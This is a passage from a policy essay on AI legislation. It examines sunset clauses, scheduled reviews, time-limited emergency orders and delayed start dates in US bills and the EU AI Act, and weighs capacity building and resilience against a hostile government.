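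Diplomacy has not reached that point. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These steps resemble the early stages of the plan by Scher and colleagues, which starts with joint declarations and secure communication between officials and limits training much later. The two governments were still arguing over AI chips and export controls when they met in Shenzhen (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). For a shared switch to work, each country would have to trust the locks in the other's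 chips.

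## AI laws with expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Legislators can put end dates on national AI rules without waiting for a treaty, because a national law does not require rival governments to trust each other. Members of the US Congress have drafted several rules with end dates since 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no end date but requires regular reviews. People lose a safeguard's protection when it expires unless legislators act, but they regain protection when an exemption from safeguards expires.

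| Text | End date or review | If nobody acts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill, 2025) | Testing program ends after 7 years | Lapses | Congress |
| Ban on state AI laws in the House budget bill (2025) | 10 years | States can regulate again | Congress |
| Great American AI Act (US draft, June 2026) | Limits on state laws and main safety duties end after 3 years | Both lapse | Congress |
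| FRONTIER Act (US bill, July 2026), emergency orders | 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | Lapse | Secretary of commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, limits on state laws | None | Continue | Congress |
| EU AI Act | Full review by August 2029, then every four years | Continues | The Commission reviews; Parliament and the Council approve changes |

### A seven-year testing program

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Anyone who developed a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million a day.

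Within 360 days, the secretary of energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results, and update it at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

This is close to the staged decision Gersen recommends, because the first stage produces information for the second. Legislators would receive new findings every year, whereas most of those who renewed Section 215 knew little about how the government used it. But the bill does not require Congress to vote on the plan or respond to it. Much of the testing would also be classified, so many members might see only a summary.

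The bill also has no rule for what the department should do with the code and weights once the program ends. The French law on AI video surveillance at least required operators to delete their data by the end of the trial. Without such a rule, the government could still hold copies of the country's most powerful models after the program expires.

In September 2026 the two senators were still pressing for a vote, citing recent attacks by AI agents. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled there would be no action on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

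### Temporary limits on state laws

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Some senators tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The temporary measure in this case was an exemption from most state safeguards, with no federal ones to replace them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that combined the two, called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. This override, which lawyers call preemption, would have ended after three years. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published by Trahan's office, says the end date would force Congress "to remain engaged on this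 issue".

The draft's main safety duties had the same three-year limit, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper. Large developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. Only the whistleblower protection had no such limit.

If Congress had let both parts expire, states could have enforced their own laws again. The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would then have provided some protection, if those states had kept them. But developers would have lost a single national rule, and supporters of regulation would have lost federal audits. The prospect of these losses would have given both sides a reason to negotiate, as the shared deadline for Section 215 did in 2015.

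Critics doubted that the exchange was worthwhile, even for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the bill would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. States could not respond to new dangers in AI development during that time, and Congress might not either. An end date limits how long states are blocked, but it does not prevent harm in the first three years.

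In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states only from imposing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The preemption has no end date, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists none for the federal safety duties either. States would keep more of their powers than under the June draft, but they would need an act of Congress to recover the powers they lost.

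Congress has not preempted state AI laws, as Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. A Senate draft from September would override those laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### Emergency orders that lapse

The FRONTIER Act does put short limits on its strongest power. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An order would work as follows:

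1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The secretary cannot issue another like it unless the facts have materially changed.
4. To continue the restriction, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
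5. The secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

Each order must also contain the conditions for ending it, much like the relaxation conditions proposed for international compute caps. The secretary must withdraw the order once the developer meets those conditions or the danger passes. A developer can apply for withdrawal and must get an answer within 14 days.

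The executive both holds the power and renews it, with no limit on the number of renewals, as with the national emergency of September 2001. Presidents have kept that emergency in force with a sentence about the continuing terrorist threat, whereas the secretary would have to explain why a particular model was still dangerous, publish the renewal and defend it in court if the developer sued. These requirements should make r, the chance that an unneeded measure ends, considerably higher than for the emergency.

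Protection is weaker in the first 45 days because, until the secretary issues a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the law itself. A pause of that length matters in a close race, as Amodei said of Anthropic's pretraining delay. A secretary who wanted to help one developer could do real damage to its rival before a judge looked at the evidence.

The bill partly addresses this by making such orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which rules out informal pressure. Officials might still restrict a model on other grounds, such as export controls, which the administration used against Fable 5.

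### Delay before a safeguard begins

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including stand-alone software that helps employers choose staff or banks decide who gets credit. Suppliers must manage the systems' risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

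The duties were postponed because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. The duties remain in law, but the postponement has the same effect as a sixteen-month exemption. The effect may last longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers significantly change the design. If that exemption follows the new date, companies have sixteen more months to sell systems that the duties may never apply to.

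The delay also weakens the Act's reviews. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must report by August 2028 on whether the high-risk list needs new categories, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. The 2028 report was originally due after two years of experience with the duties for stand-alone systems. Unless the report is also postponed, it will now draw on eight months of experience, slightly less than France's inconclusive evaluation of AI video surveillance did.

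The Act stays in force whatever the Commission reports in these reviews. The Commission's power to revise the high-risk list by itself lasts five years, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council of member governments objects.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and later postponed its start to June 30, 2026. The state replaced the law in May 2026, as Gaikwad and colleagues mention, before legislators could learn how the original version worked. They may have been right to replace it, but a delay gives opponents more time to defeat a rule before anyone has benefited from it.

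A law can also take effect too early. Frazier recommends "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. His example is California's privacy agency, which fell behind in writing its rules, so a court delayed enforcement. Weak enforcement also makes a trial less useful, because legislators cannot judge whether a requirement works if nobody has carried it out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements, which could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of them.

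A sunrise clause needs a final date, because otherwise a government could block a law by never hiring the staff to enforce it. The European Commission first proposed that the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems start once standards were available, and by December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems. Parliament and the Council preferred to make that a fixed date. A fixed date is easier for companies to plan for, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

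### Expiry dates in misinformation laws

AI laws are too recent for many to have expired, but misinformation laws are older and increasingly cover AI-generated content. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) surveys 409 laws, policies, drafts and reports from 1995 to 2025. These measures can protect against one danger while creating another. Of the 409, 59 percent provide for imprisonment and about a quarter let an official body decide what is true.

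The researchers found that sunset clauses and compulsory reviews were uncommon except in COVID-19 measures, many of which had fixed expiry dates. Governments or courts had repealed, withdrawn, replaced or invalidated 34 of the surveyed measures, including 16 temporary COVID-19 measures that ended with the emergency. Another 282 were still in operation, and the researchers could not establish the status of 42.

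In the Philippines, an emergency law passed in March 2020 expired that June, and several bills to extend it failed. Five years later, legislators introduced a new bill against false information that again covered public health. Legislators can revive an expired power, as Canada's did in 2013, but in both countries its supporters had to argue for it again.

The COVID-19 measures show that governments sometimes let emergency powers end. But almost everyone could see that the pandemic emergency was over. Terrorism has no such clear end, and the dangers of AI may not either, so the COVID-19 measures are a poor guide to whether a government would give up an AI safeguard.

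The survey also cannot provide a value for r, because its discussion of sunset clauses doesn't count the measures that had one. Without that count, nobody can use it to calculate what share expired on time and what share governments renewed. The survey covers national measures but not those of American states, and most of its searches were in English. Abbas and colleagues make no causal claims, and they list enforcement and court outcomes among the things they still need to record systematically. Their data show whether a measure is in force, but not whether governments rolled back its prosecutions, databases or staff.

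Courts ended some of the measures that had no expiry date. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down rules that let an Indian government unit label reports about the government as false, and in November 2025 Mongolia's constitutional court struck down a criminal ban on false information. The researchers consider such cases too few to establish a pattern, but they resemble the British ruling against detention without trial.

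### How long a term should be

An AI model can become obsolete within months, while Congress may take years to pass a law. Eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If every AI law expired after a year, Congress would probably miss deadlines or pass extensions without looking closely, as Britain's Parliament often did with laws that needed yearly renewal.

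A term also has to be long enough to gather evidence about how the law works. If a law gives developers a year to comply, as the FRONTIER Act generally does, and Congress needs another year to negotiate a renewal, a three-year term leaves only one year of evidence. A seven-year term leaves five, but some of that evidence will concern models that few people still use. A term of four or five years would leave two or three years of evidence, which seems a reasonable compromise if legislators also receive yearly public reports.

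Laws with longer terms can still face a last-minute fight over renewal. A 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks was set to expire after ten years. The Great American AI Act would have extended it to 2035, but Roll Call reported that a dispute over the government's cybersecurity agency was one obstacle to a long renewal.

Parts of an AI law may become outdated well before the whole law expires. Both the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define the models they cover. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as the estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests, after three years developers could match a model trained at the threshold with less than 4 × 10^24 operations. The threshold would still cover the largest new models, but not smaller ones with the same dangerous abilities.

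Neither bill lets an agency easily correct this. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the secretary of energy can propose a new definition, but Congress has to approve it by joint resolution. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would review the threshold every two years but could only raise it, so more frequent reviews would achieve little.

Legislators can avoid choosing a single interval by giving different decisions to different bodies. The FRONTIER Act does this in part, with orders about a single model that last weeks or months and yearly reviews of the rules for developers' safety plans. An outside auditor would also lose its license if the under secretary found that new technology had made the auditor's methods obsolete. This kind of event-based trigger allows a response to a sudden advance before the next scheduled review, but someone has to notice the advance and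 be willing to act on it.

Frazier suggests that university AI law centers help set criteria in advance for judging a law, then evaluate it independently. This would address the main weakness of the French video trial, which had no standard for failure. Frazier warns that if a sunset clause has unclear criteria, companies have to guess how much to change for a law that may not last.

### Building capacity before rules

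In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI propose postponing most heavy AI rules while preparing to write better ones. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what its abilities, benefits and dangers will be. They also assume that governments will have to oversee it to some degree because of its military importance, and that governments need years to build the institutions for this, so they cannot wait until such AI exists.

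They conclude that governments should acquire information, expert staff and flexible legal powers now. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, puts reporting requirements and whistleblower protections first. Governments should also make it easier to hire AI experts, support independent testing and avoid broad early bans on state laws. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft had some of these features. It would have raised the budget of the federal center that tests AI from $15 million to $100 million a year.

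They argue against early rules partly because legislators predict technology badly. In 1992 Congress regulated home audio taping, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. Winter and Bullock add that regulation tends to be "stickier" than people expect. The misinformation survey offers some support for this. About 85 percent of the countries and territories with a binding law on the subject had one basic law that they had changed little, although some of those laws may have worked well enough.

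Sunset clauses and radical optionality are both ways to deal with rules that tend to persist after they are no longer needed. Radical optionality does not depend on legislators ending anything. In the worked example, it raises *a*, the chance that a government can still adopt a safeguard once it knows the danger is real. It is most attractive when *r* is low, because a government that rarely ends unneeded measures should be slower to adopt them.

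But preparation does not protect people as the safeguard itself would. If someone steals and spreads a dangerous model's weights before the government uses its new powers, better staff cannot get them back. Winter and Bullock accept that dire and imminent risks could require real restrictions. Under their approach, officials must still decide when risks have reached that point, and they may disagree about that as much as they now disagree about regulation.

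Some of the disagreement with supporters of stricter rules is about political feasibility. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so even people who want one should support capacity building in the meantime. Their argument is persuasive as long as preparation does not become a reason to put off stronger measures indefinitely.

They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation. They write that a policy with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 5 percent chance of improving how transformative AI arrives would be worth many times its cost. This reasoning works for spending, but it also applies to harm. If expert staff, detailed information and emergency powers had even a small chance of helping a government abuse advanced AI, that chance would matter too because the stakes are so high.

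Bullock concedes that he cannot rule out abuse. A libertarian, he writes, might see the plan as giving the government a hammer and promising it will not imagine nails. He expects companies to benefit anyway, because a government with competent staff can regulate precisely if the public suddenly demands action. But competence also makes a government better at misusing its powers, and capacity is hard to roll back. A legislature can repeal a rule in one vote, but a trained agency keeps its expertise, contacts and knowledge of each company's weaknesses.

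### Laws for a hostile government

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that legislators should write AI laws that still work when the executive branch is hostile to their purpose. The essay takes the idea from engineering, where a well-designed airplane can still land after an engine fails. It cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded within a week of taking office, and the Defense Department's retaliation against Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. A hostile government can therefore do damage by dropping safeguards and by using its powers against companies that resist it.

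One remedy is a default that takes effect when officials do nothing. Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court. An unfriendly department could delay the case for six months by not acting, but it could not keep the case out of court that way. According to the essay, officials might instead rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline.

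A short time limit on emergency orders makes it harder for a hostile government to keep using them. But an end date on audits, incident reports or whistleblower protection lets that government remove a check on its own conduct just by blocking renewal. Legislators who fear abuse should therefore put the shortest terms on powers to restrict people or companies, and make these checks permanent. The June draft made whistleblower protection permanent, but not audits.

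The FRONTIER Act would give the executive most of the important decisions. The secretary of commerce would issue emergency orders and appoint the under secretary, who would license auditors and could revoke their licenses. State attorneys general could help enforce the disclosure and audit duties, so some enforcement could continue even if the federal government did not act. But only the federal attorney general could enforce an emergency order, and states could not add their own duties in the three areas the bill reserves for federal law.

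The Asterisk essay acknowledges that spreading authority more widely can slow useful government action, and that some states will write bad laws. The delay could be dangerous during a fast-moving AI emergency. The essay still argues for decentralization at this early stage, because nobody yet knows which risks most need a federal response.

The essay also proposes expert help for state governments, based at the Federal Trade Commission and protected by statute. That protection may now be weaker than the essay assumes because, as a reader of Bullock's article pointed out, the Supreme Court ended the commission's independence from the president in June 2026. The essay also suggests restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own scientific advice from the 1970s. A president could not easily control an office that belongs to Congress, but Congress defunded the original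 in 1995.
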